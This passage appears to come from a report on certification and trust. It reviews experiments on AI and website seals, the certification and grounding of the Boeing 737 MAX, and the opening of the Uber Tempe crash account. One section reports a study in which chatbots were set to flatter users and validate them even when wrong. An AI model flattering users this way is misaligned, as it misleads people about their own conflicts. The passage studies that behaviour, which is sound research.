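One way to supply that reason is to plant faults. The 3ie report mentions a theoretical scheme in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. This was impractical in Gujarat, where it would have meant asking plants to pollute more. It is much easier with software. The researchers who built an online shop with twelve known flaws used this method to test the sellers of security seals. A regulator could do the same regularly and publish what each certifier missed. The results would show only how well certifiers find the kinds of fault somebody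 has already thought of.

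## How people respond to seals and labels in controlled experiments

Researchers can test how a certification mark affects people's beliefs by showing everyone the same product and randomly choosing who sees it with the mark. Any difference in trust between the two groups beyond chance then comes from the mark. The products in these experiments are usually invented.

The results depend on what researchers measure. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from how trustworthy people think it is, and trust, which is an attitude, from trusting behaviour. Most label experiments measure attitudes by asking people to rate their trust on a scale. To compare results across scales, researchers often divide the difference between two groups' average ratings by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, the resulting effect size is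 small at 0.2, medium at 0.5 and large at 0.8.

### AI labels that raised trust

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, a sample that matched the census for age and gender. Each participant picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music, and rated how much they would trust each on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then described the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss mark that companies can earn by passing an audit against 35 criteria. Participants rated the same systems again, imagining that each system had the label.

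Average trust rose by 9.1 points for high-stakes uses (from 49.4 to 58.5) and by 6.6 points for low-stakes ones (from 66.7 to 73.3). Willingness to use the systems rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points, respectively. Scharowski and colleagues report effect sizes between 0.27 and 0.51, but they divided the average change by the variation in how much each person's rating changed. Dividing by the variation in people's first ratings, which is closer to what researchers do when they compare separate groups, gives about 0.18 to 0.30.

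Even these smaller figures may be too high, because the survey had no control group. Between the two ratings, participants read about the audit and rated how important its criteria were to them, so they could easily guess what the researchers expected. The researchers' interviews with 12 people suggest that people may trust the label without knowing what it covers. Eleven said that its definition of "security" matched their own, but only two said the same of "fair user interaction". Some worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

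*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that compared separate groups, with 128, 232 and 846 participants. Participants in the first two imagined applying for a job through an AI system called MyJob. In the first, a label raised ratings of the system's competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale and intention to use it by 1.10. In the second, a plain label raised competence ratings by 2.06 points, and a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised them by 2.63.

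The researchers had recruited these participants through social media and direct messages. The third experiment used a sample meant to represent the British population, and the effects were much smaller. The label with the seven principles raised competence ratings by about 0.8 points and intention to use by about 0.6. All three experiments measured attitudes to fictional systems.

The third experiment may also overstate what a label adds, because participants in the comparison group read that the system "has not received a certification label". Sellers rarely volunteer this, and the statement alone may have lowered trust. De Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less. That reaction is less sensible when few makers apply for the label, because many good systems will then lack it.

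### AI labels that made little difference

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect people's trust in AI systems. The study was preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plan before collecting the data. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. This result is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups, because people who trust institutions may differ from others in many ways. Participants said they most wanted seals that verify the AI system, which was also the kind they understood least.

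Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a certain property for every possible input. For a robo-adviser, a program that invests clients' money, the proof might show that it never recommends a risky portfolio to a risk-averse client. Ordinary testing covers only a sample of cases, so a proof is much stronger evidence about the property it covers. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a proof also earns more trust, and compared people's stated trust with how much they would invest.

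The experiment had 520 participants, whom the researchers recruited in Germany through the survey platform Prolific. They imagined inheriting €100,000 and chose how much of it to hand over to an adviser at an online bank. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four advisers:

- a robo-adviser with no information about quality checks
- the same robo-adviser with a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars
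- the same robo-adviser with a formal proof that it worked correctly
- a certified human adviser

Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust in the robo-adviser. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.16 with no information, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. Ratings of its dependability were also almost identical. People who read about the proof felt they understood the adviser better (3.30 against 2.95 with no information), although the text barely explained how the proof worked.

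The average investment was €51,673 with no information, €54,454 with the certificate and €56,020 with the proof. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.54). Tausch and colleagues point to the medians, which were €50,000 for the first two groups and €65,000 for the third, and suggest that seals might affect behaviour without people being aware of it. But many participants chose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few people choosing differently could move the median a long way. Based on the published averages, the proof's true effect could be anything from a decrease of about €3,000 to an increase of about €12,000. A modest effect on investment is therefore possible, but the experiment doesn't establish one.

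Participants who reported more trust invested more, but reported trust accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the amounts. A researcher who measures only trust could easily misjudge what people will do. The money was imaginary, however, so even the amounts were what participants said they would invest, with nothing at stake.

A single result that depended a good deal on luck affected participants' trust in the adviser far more than certification did, including a proof that covered every case. The researchers told half the participants that, five years later, the adviser had gained 10% a year, and told the rest that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was much higher after a gain (effect size 1.25), even though the text attributed the outcome partly to the market.

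The wording may explain why these labels had so little effect. Participants who saw the certificate also read that it did not ensure that the robo-adviser worked correctly, and those who saw the proof read that it did not ensure appropriate standards and processes. Both Scharowski et al. and de Almeida et al. presented their labels more favourably. If the disclaimers were the reason, describing honestly what a certificate covers may make it much less reassuring.

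### The trust tipping point

Another explanation for the mixed results is that a seal helps only if people do not already trust the product enough. *Two Worlds of Trust for Potential E-Commerce Users* argues that distrust takes mental effort, so once new visitors decide a website is trustworthy enough, they stop thinking about trust and consider other things, such as how the site looks. The paper calls this threshold the "trust tipping point".

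*Stumbling over the Trust Tipping Point* (Adam, Niehage and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the effect of seals depends on how trustworthy a website already seems. In a randomised online experiment with 240 people, seals made a website seem more trustworthy if it started below a certain threshold of trustworthiness, but had no significant effect above it. *The Contingent Effects of IS Certifications on the Trustworthiness of Websites* (Adam, Lins and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in an online experiment with 191 people. A follow-up field experiment in the same paper recorded whether 306 participants actually registered with a website. Seals did not make registration more likely when the site was already above the threshold.

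An experiment of that size could miss a useful effect. If half the participants saw a seal and a fifth of the others registered, the seal would have to raise the registration rate to about a third for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

The experiments by Adam and colleagues support only an upper limit, but some accounts of the theory add a lower one. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of AI labels, describes labels as most effective for moderately trustworthy systems and less effective at either extreme. A lower limit is plausible, because someone convinced that a site is fraudulent may assume its seal is fake.

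The AI experiments fit the theory only partly. In the Swiss survey, trust rose more for high-stakes uses, where it had started lower, although high ratings also have less room to rise. De Almeida and colleagues found no significant difference between high and low stakes. Trust in the robo-adviser started near the middle of the scale, but the labels did not raise it. A lower threshold could explain that result, but it could also explain why any other label had no effect. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to specify the threshold in advance.

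If the theory is right, a seal helps most when a product looks untrustworthy, so sellers of such products have the strongest reason to buy seals. Similarly, Edelman's model predicts that obscure shops gain more from seals than famous shops do. A strict certifier can then do a lot of good by identifying sound products that look unconvincing, while a lax one mostly helps bad products overcome justified suspicion.

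### When people doubt the certifier

In *Why so skeptical?*, Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier research made seals look better than they are, because it often used well-known seals and introduced them favourably. They ran an online experiment with 757 people in the United States, using an invented cloud storage service with an invented security seal. Every participant saw the seal. Four groups then read a magazine article about it, and a control group did not. The articles described the seal as either reliable or unreliable, and its issuer as either credible or not.

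Participants who read that the seal was reliable and its issuer credible were significantly less sceptical than those in the other three article groups. Which article people read accounted for about 9% of the variation in disbelief in the seal and 7% of the variation in mistrust of its issuer, a moderate effect. When the article called the seal reliable but its issuer not credible, people still rated the seal about as unreliable as when the article criticised both.

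People who doubted the seal or its issuer also felt less protected by the storage company and mistrusted it more. Lins and colleagues call this a "boomerang effect", in which a seal that people doubt harms the company displaying it. The experiment only partly supports that conclusion. The researchers randomly assigned the articles, but the link between doubting the seal and mistrusting the company comes from answers to a single questionnaire. Nobody saw the service without a seal, so the results cannot show that a discredited seal is worse than none. The experiment also measured only attitudes.

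The experiment does show that people can tell a good certifier from a bad one when someone gives them the facts. This is encouraging for proposals to publish certifiers' error rates or complaints about them. But outside an experiment, few people read an article about a seal before using a website.

### Warnings about flattering AI

Unlike a certificate, a warning states that a product may do harm, and it can be issued without testing that particular product. Experiments on warnings are still useful here because they can show whether a label that changes people's opinion of a system also changes how much the system influences them.

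*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on chatbots that flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no label or one of three banners. One said only that the chatbot was AI. Another warned that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third added that this behaviour had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

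The plain notice had no detectable effect. The two warnings slightly lowered participants' trust in the chatbot, their ratings of its objectivity and their willingness to use it again, with effect sizes between 0.11 and 0.18. Neither warning made people feel significantly less in the right about their conflict or significantly more willing to apologise or make amends. These outcomes were also self-reported, and nobody checked whether participants apologised.

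The paper's title suggests a sharper contrast than the data support. The more severe warning lowered the chatbot's rating for objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09. Only the first result was statistically significant, but the two estimates are almost the same. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance to treat an effect below 0.15 as too small to matter. For belief in being right, the margin of error extends to about 0.20, so the data don't rule out an effect large enough to matter. The evidence on making amends is clearer, because the estimated effect of the more severe warning was almost zero and the margin of error rules out an improvement as large as 0.15.

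A small change in how people rate an adviser may therefore do little to protect them from bad advice. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works partly by making people feel understood, and the warnings did not change that feeling. Every participant used a flattering chatbot, so the experiment could not show whether a warning helps people tell a flattering chatbot from an honest one.

### Whether labels help people trust the right systems

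Most of these experiments test whether a label raises trust in one product, or in several products of unspecified quality. They cannot show whether people trust good systems more than bad ones, as calibrated trust requires. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) treats justified distrust as a proper aim for data security and privacy labels, but also uses hypothetical products.

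In an experiment reported in *Certified But Imperfect*, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The system was either reliable or unreliable, and either certified or not. According to OwnYourAI's summary of the paper, certification raised trust before use from 3.19 to 3.53 and made people slightly less vigilant. After people had used the system, its reliability mattered most, and certification no longer had a direct effect on trust. People felt more let down when a certified system performed badly, and this reduced their trust. Tausch and colleagues had found no clear sign of a similar backlash after investment losses.

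The summary also reports that certification led users of the unreliable system to follow its correct advice more often. But relying on a system well also means rejecting its wrong advice, and a label that made users accept everything would lead them to follow more of both.

Good experience with an AI system can correct a misleading label only if people find out whether the system was right. *Understanding How Information Asymmetries About AI System Capabilities Affect Market Outcomes* (2026) notes that users often cannot verify an AI system's quality even after using it. A full test of calibrated trust would therefore need to include cases where people get feedback on the system's accuracy and cases where they don't.

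Such an experiment could ask people to judge from photographs whether mushrooms are edible, and pay them for each correct answer. They would first answer alone, then see an AI system's advice and give a final answer. Each person would work with several systems, half of them right 90% of the time and half only 60%. The researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups. One group would see no labels. The other three would see labels on some systems, awarded at random in one group, by a lax test in another and by a strict test in the third, with an accurate description of the method.

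The table shows what would happen if people followed a labelled system's advice 85% of the time and an unlabelled system's 40% of the time, regardless of how the label was awarded. As in the earlier examples, the lax test passes 95% of good systems and 60% of bad ones, and the strict test passes 80% of good systems and 5% of bad ones.

| How systems get the label | Advice followed from good systems | Advice followed from bad systems | Average | Gap |
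|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, for half of them | 63% | 63% | 63% | 0 points |
| Lax test | 83% | 67% | 75% | 16 points |
| Strict test | 76% | 42% | 59% | 34 points |

The lax label produces the most reliance on AI, so it would look best to anyone who measured only average trust. The strict label produces the least, but it does the most to steer people towards good systems. If people have nothing but the label to go on, the gap is:

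(share of good systems labelled − share of bad systems labelled) × (how often people follow labelled systems − how often they follow unlabelled ones)

Comparisons of certified and uncertified products provide evidence about the first part of this formula, and most label experiments measure something like the second. The proposed experiment would also show whether the second part depends on the first. People who understood the labels would rely on the strict one much more than the lax one and ignore the random one. If all three had the same effect, the labels would only be reassuring people.

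The researchers should record how often participants follow correct advice, how often they reject wrong advice, and how carefully they check the advice. Half the participants should learn the right answer after each photograph, and the rest only at the end. The experiment would need to be large. If separate groups used the good and bad systems, detecting a difference in the label's effect between the groups would take about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. Having each person use both kinds of system should reduce that number.

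## The Boeing 737 MAX: how it was certified, grounded and approved again

The FAA approved the design of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the airliners later crashed within five months of each other. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The fullest account of that approval is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on the accident reports, internal emails and interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its judgements of Boeing and the FAA are severe. However, other investigators made several of the same findings.

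### How the FAA approves a changed design

The FAA issues a type certificate to approve an aircraft's design, a production certificate to allow a manufacturer to build it, and an airworthiness certificate to confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. The MAX has had problems with both its design and its assembly. A design flaw affects every aircraft, however well the factory builds them, while a badly fitted part can make one aircraft dangerous even if the design is sound.

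A manufacturer that changes an approved design can apply for an amended type certificate, which is usually quicker and cheaper than a new one. The manufacturer proposes a plan for showing that the changed aircraft meets the rules, then carries out the analyses and flight tests. The FAA or its delegates decide whether the results show compliance. If the changes are extensive enough, the FAA must investigate almost the whole design again, but it has considerable discretion in deciding which changes are that extensive.

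The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth model derived from it. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG, 2020), Boeing applied in January 2012 to amend the 737's type certificate to include the MAX, and the FAA approved the amendment on 8 March 2017. Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo and wanted the MAX to feel like earlier 737s, so that airlines would not have to pay for much new pilot training.

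Boeing employees did much of the certification work under the FAA's delegation programme, Organization Designation Authorization. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 company employees. The employees who act for the FAA, known as authorised representatives, remain on Boeing's payroll.

This system depends on the representatives telling the FAA about problems, and the House committee found cases where they did not. In 2013 one representative agreed with a plan to describe new flight-control software as part of an existing function, which would avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about how the same software would respond to faulty data, but did not pass them on to the FAA.

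### What MCAS did

The software was called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. If an aircraft's nose points too high relative to the oncoming air, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. MCAS was meant to prevent this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

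The MAX had two sensors that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down. Pilots could counteract the movement, but MCAS would start again after five seconds if the sensor still gave a high reading. To keep it from restarting, they had to flip two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser controls.

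Boeing gave MCAS more authority over the stabiliser after the early safety assessment. It changed the system's design again during flight testing without redoing the analysis of what would happen if MCAS failed. The table compares the evidence behind the certificate with what investigators later learned. Most of the table comes from a presentation Boeing gave the FAA in December 2018, after the first crash.

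| Evidence or assumption behind the certificate | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| A hazard table described the effects of an MCAS failure | It used the preliminary limits on MCAS's authority, not those of the certified design |
| Boeing analysed single and multiple failures | It finished before the design change and did not repeat the analysis |
| Engineers judged that they need not analyse a false reading from one sensor | A false reading from one sensor set off MCAS in both crashes |
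| Boeing deemed repeated activation no worse than a single activation | MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one |
| FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds | A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 |
| A standard alert would warn pilots if the two sensors disagreed | The alert did not work on most of the MAX fleet |

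The analyses may have been sound for an earlier version of MCAS, but they were weak evidence about the version that airlines flew. The broken alert was a different problem, because the delivered aircraft lacked a feature that the FAA had certified.

One slow response in a simulator cannot show how often pilots would fail, but it should have prompted more tests because the pilot had found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Boeing told the House committee that it could find no record of sharing the result with the FAA, and the rules did not require it to.

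### What the FAA and pilots knew

The FAA was partly to blame for not knowing enough about MCAS. Courthouse News, citing the inspector general's timeline, reports that the agency's flight-test staff knew about the changes to MCAS but nobody told its certification engineers. According to The Columbian, the inspector general later found that these engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash.

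The FAA also commissioned an outside review, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The review team included representatives of the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities (Bellamy, 2019). According to Reuters, the team found that the documents Boeing sent to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as "a complete and integrated function". It also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of the employees who acted for the agency (Insurance Journal, 2019). AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it.

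Most pilots knew nothing about MCAS. In March 2016 the FAA approved Boeing's request to remove it from the flight manual, and in January 2017 the agency also dropped it from its report on pilot training. The official reason was that unnecessary information might confuse pilots. Yet the design relied on pilots as the backup if the single sensor failed. A Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union in November 2018 that the MCAS function and a trained pilot "are part of the system".

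Boeing and the FAA argued that pilots did not need to know about MCAS, because a malfunction would look like a runaway stabiliser, an emergency they had already trained for. Some evidence supports this. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and the crew landed safely after flipping the two switches. But a third pilot, travelling in the spare seat, had recognised the problem and told them what to do. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know they had been used.

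The airlines and their suppliers also made mistakes. A mechanic had fitted the Lion Air aircraft with a reconditioned sensor from a repair company in Florida. The FAA later revoked the company's certificate after finding that it had failed to complete and keep the required records for nearly ten years. Poor maintenance helps explain why the sensor failed, but not why one bad sensor could bring down the aircraft.

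In February 2019, a draft review of MCAS by an FAA office found no breach of the rules, although some of the evidence of compliance existed only in Boeing's emails and internal documents. The House committee takes this as proof that the rules need fixing, because an aircraft that met them crashed twice. A finding of compliance is evidence of safety only if the rules cover the hazard and the analysis describes the actual aircraft.

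### The FAA's estimate of future crashes

The FAA did not ground the MAX after the Lion Air crash. On 7 November 2018 it ordered airlines to tell pilots that a faulty sensor could push the nose down, and to remind them how to respond. The order did not mention MCAS, and the FAA has acknowledged that it deleted a reference to the system from an earlier draft. Most pilots first learned that MCAS existed from a message Boeing sent to airlines on 10 November.

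On 3 December the FAA estimated that there would be 15.4 fatal crashes if Boeing never fixed the software, even with the new order in force. FlightGlobal reports that the calculation assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft and that 1% of crews would fail to follow the procedure. The House committee says the estimate covered 30 years and implied about one crash every two years and more than 2,900 deaths. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the period as 45 years, which would mean about one crash every three years.

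The FAA used the analysis to decide how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS. It expected the new software by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. This was less reckless than it sounds beside a forecast of 15 crashes, because the forecast was for a much larger fleet over several decades. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, they accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15.4 crashes is one per 9,350 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for the seven months until July would accumulate about 233 aircraft-years. The FAA's figures therefore implied roughly a 1 in 40 chance of another crash before the fix, or 1 in 60 if each aircraft flew for 45 years.

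That is still a high risk of losing an airliner, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that only 1% of crews would fail. If half failed, the same calculation would predict 1.25 crashes before July. By December two crews had faced the fault. One had crashed, and the other had needed a third pilot to save the plane. Two flights are too few for a reliable estimate, especially since a crash revealed the fault, but they were a reason to doubt that 99% of crews would cope.

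The second crash came 14 weeks after the FAA made its estimate. Between the estimate and the crash, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, briefed the House committee's leaders. They say that he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off". Bahrami told the committee's staff that he did not know the details of the estimate. The FAA would not say which other senior officials had seen it.

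Boeing said that its analysis agreed with the FAA's and that both had followed the established process. HSToday reports that the inspector general also found that the FAA had followed its process, but identified weaknesses in the process itself. The FAA had not updated the underlying guidance in over a decade and lacked data on how pilots react in emergencies. The Columbian reports that in 2022 a National Academies panel called for a substantial overhaul of the method, and that the FAA declined to discuss the 2018 estimate with the panel.

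### The grounding

The day after the Ethiopian crash, the FAA told other countries' authorities that it had no data to act on. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX first, and the FAA followed on 13 March. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that the inspector general found the FAA had been waiting for more detailed data and had not overruled its own staff.

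The investigations contain little evidence that the FAA approved the MAX to reassure the public. In 1996, Congress had removed the agency's duty to promote aviation, and the main pressures that investigators documented were cost, schedule and Boeing's influence. The FAA's caution about grounding the aircraft is better evidence of a wish to reassure the public, but an agency that wants firm evidence before it acts would behave in much the same way. The problem was that the FAA required firm evidence of danger before grounding an aircraft it had approved on weak evidence of safety.

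### How the MAX compared with its predecessor

By the time of the grounding, the MAX had suffered about two fatal crashes per million flights, according to industry estimates in ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. The same article gives a Boeing figure of one fatal crash per 10 million flights for the previous generation of 737. The comparison is:

- MAX: 2 crashes ÷ about 1 million flights = 2 per million
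- Previous 737: 1 crash ÷ 10 million flights = 0.1 per million
- Ratio: 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20

Based on an unofficial flight total that may be too high, the MAX's fatal crash rate was about 20 times the earlier model's. The House committee's delivery figures imply a fleet of about 240 aircraft at the first crash and 387 at the second. If the fleet grew steadily, it accumulated about 285 aircraft-years. At five flights a day per aircraft, that would be about 520,000 flights and 3.8 crashes per million flights, nearly 40 times the earlier model's rate.

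Two crashes are too few to estimate the crash rate precisely, but if the MAX had been as safe as its predecessor, the chance of two or more fatal crashes in a million flights would have been about 1 in 200. The two crashes also shared a cause, which makes coincidence even less likely. Both models had FAA type approval, so a passenger could not have told from the certificate alone which was safer.

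### The return to service

The FAA approved the MAX's return on 18 November 2020, 20 months after grounding it. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) describes seven safety issues the agency identified from the two accidents. The first two were the reliance on one sensor and the repeated MCAS commands (FAA, 2021). Boeing submitted a new software design that used both flight-control computers at the same time, and the FAA ran several tests of how it behaved when components failed.

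Some of the steps before the return could have uncovered a fault, while others mainly showed that the FAA had confidence in the aircraft.

| Step | What it could uncover | Main value |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the new software under failure conditions | Dangerous behaviour in the revised design | Testing |
| The FAA judged the design changes itself instead of delegating the work | Problems that Boeing's representatives might not report | Testing |
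| Boeing documented the effects of its changes on the stabiliser's speed trim system | Interactions that separate reviews might miss | Testing |
| An FAA advisory board checked the project team's work | Major issues or risky design features that the team had overlooked | Testing |
| Regulators and airline crews from several countries reviewed the proposed training | Wrong assumptions about pilots | Testing |
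| The FAA published a summary of its review | Gaps that outside experts could spot | Both |
| The FAA's head flew the aircraft | Obvious handling problems, but almost nothing about rare failures | Showing confidence |

A Union College guide describes the advisory board's tasks. Good Morning America reported that crews and officials from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union met in London in September 2020 for the training review.

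The flight by the agency's head, Steve Dickson, was weak evidence that the fix worked, because even the original MAX landed safely almost every time. At two crashes per million flights, a single flight on the flawed version had a 99.9998% chance of landing safely, so a safe landing has a likelihood ratio barely above 1. Dickson's willingness to fly did show that he believed in the fix, but it was not a demanding test of that belief, because his risk would have been tiny even if the fix had not worked.

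The length of the grounding is a better sign that the review was serious. In November 2018 a Boeing official predicted that the software fix would take perhaps six weeks, but reviewers kept finding new problems, and Boeing had to redesign more than MCAS. Approval is stronger evidence of safety when the aircraft could have failed the review, as the MAX did for a long time. Polls about flying on the MAX measure whether the public accepted this evidence and don't measure the aircraft's safety.

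### The 2020 law and later design approvals

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It required changes to how the FAA certifies aircraft and strengthened staffing in the division that oversees Boeing, according to Airfreight.news. The Senate Commerce Committee later asked the inspector general to check independently whether the FAA was complying, although the agency was already briefing the committee's staff every quarter.

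The law's effects are clearest in the approval of two later versions of the aircraft. On 3 August 2026 the FAA (2026) approved the smaller MAX 7 after almost a decade of review. The agency says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors, all areas where the original approval had failed. It also required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts, and a redesigned engine anti-ice system. The FAA approved the larger MAX 10 in October (Haynes, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*).

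Pilot training still has gaps. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* describes an engine feature that can let smoke into the cockpit, as happened twice in 2023. The inspector general found that flight simulators did not adequately reproduce the feature or the smoke. As with MCAS, safety depends partly on pilots handling a hazard their training has not properly covered.

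### Checks on each aircraft

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Flying's *DOT Audit* attributes the failure to improper installation and reports no serious injuries. This was a production fault, so even a perfect design review would not have prevented it.

Boeing's power to certify its own finished aircraft did not cause the failure either. The FAA had taken that power away for the MAX in 2019 and had issued every airworthiness certificate itself since then, including the one for the Alaska aircraft. Moving the final decision from Boeing to the government did not help, because the final check did not reveal a mistake made earlier on the production line.

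The FAA responded by limiting MAX production, auditing the production line and increasing its monitoring. Its policy required 18 routine audits a year for all of Boeing and its suppliers, and it exceeded its minimum at 737 and 787 facilities and suppliers from 2021 to 2023. The Anchorage Daily News (2024) reports that the inspector general nevertheless called the policy inadequate for a company of Boeing's size. DOT OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concludes that the FAA's oversight was not effective. The audits were easy to count, as Power would have predicted, but their number was weak evidence of whether they found the faults that mattered.

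The FAA has since returned some control to Boeing. It raised the production limit in October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*). From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks for some MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. That aim is sensible because the door plug fault arose during assembly.

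On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could again issue the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft, starting on 20 July. It said that eight months of data showed comparable production quality whether Boeing or the FAA had issued the certificates. The agency will continue its inspections and audits.

Alternating weeks allow a fairer comparison than most, because both issuers were certifying aircraft from the same factories over the same period. But the FAA's announcement gave no figures, and Boeing knew which weeks were its own. Similar results also don't show that either issuer catches rare faults. If one aircraft in 1,000 has a dangerous fault and the two issuers certify 400 aircraft between them, there is a 67% chance that none of the 400 has the fault, in which case a careless issuer would look as good as a careful one.

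A stronger test would copy the spot checks in Gujarat. FAA inspectors could re-examine, without warning, a random sample of the aircraft Boeing had certified and publish what Boeing had missed. Since the door plug failure showed that the FAA's own checks could fail too, a separate team should re-examine some of the aircraft the agency certified.

### The case for delegation

There are strong practical reasons for delegation. Taking the work back would be expensive, and Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone else. Time that government engineers spend on routine matters is also time they can't spend on new and dangerous ones, which is why the programme was originally meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work.

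American aviation also became extremely safe while manufacturers were doing much of their own certification, which is good evidence that a very safe system can include delegation. The FAA (2019) told Congress that the risk of a fatal commercial accident in the United States had fallen by 94% since 1997. There had been one passenger death in the previous ten years, over more than 90 million flights.

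The record is much weaker evidence about how well delegation handles a new design. It also reflects better pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance, as well as the use of older aircraft whose faults were already known. It leaves out both MAX crashes because they happened abroad. A few crashes in a small new fleet can reveal a serious flaw in certification while barely changing the average for the whole system.

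The MAX also shows that the FAA cannot easily limit delegation to low-risk work if it relies on the manufacturer to identify the risks. Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, so the software received less scrutiny than it needed. The people making such judgements also need protection from their employer. In a draft internal survey, 43% of the FAA safety staff who responded thought the agency delegated too much, and 34% gave fear of retribution as a reason colleagues did not report safety problems. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing's arrangements did not make its representatives independent enough.

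After the door plug failure, the FAA said it was time to re-examine delegation and considered giving some of the work to independent third parties. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's authority for another three years. Independent inspectors would not face the pressure of working for Boeing, but they would still need Boeing to tell them when a design had changed.

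## The Uber crash in Tempe and the approval of self-driving cars

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents.

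### What permission Uber needed

Uber did not need a permit to test in Arizona. A 2015 order from the state's governor allowed automated vehicles on public roads as long as someone, inside the vehicle or elsewhere, could direct the vehicle if necessary. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required companies testing cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars met a few basic requirements. The state had no process for checking these statements. Uber always had an operator in the car, so it did not have to submit a statement, and it never sent the state a statement or an application while testing in Tempe.

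Federal law added little because the safety standards, which the Volvo met, did not cover driving software. Uber's modifications did not affect the car's compliance. Volvo's certification applied to a car with a human driver. No authority had judged whether Uber's software could drive safely or whether Uber was testing it safely.

### The last six seconds

The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. The table combines the software's records with video of the operator.

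| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car or operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | The operator looked down |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No response |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, standing still | No response |
| 3.9 | A vehicle moving along the next lane | No response, at 243 feet |
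| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | No response |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | No response |
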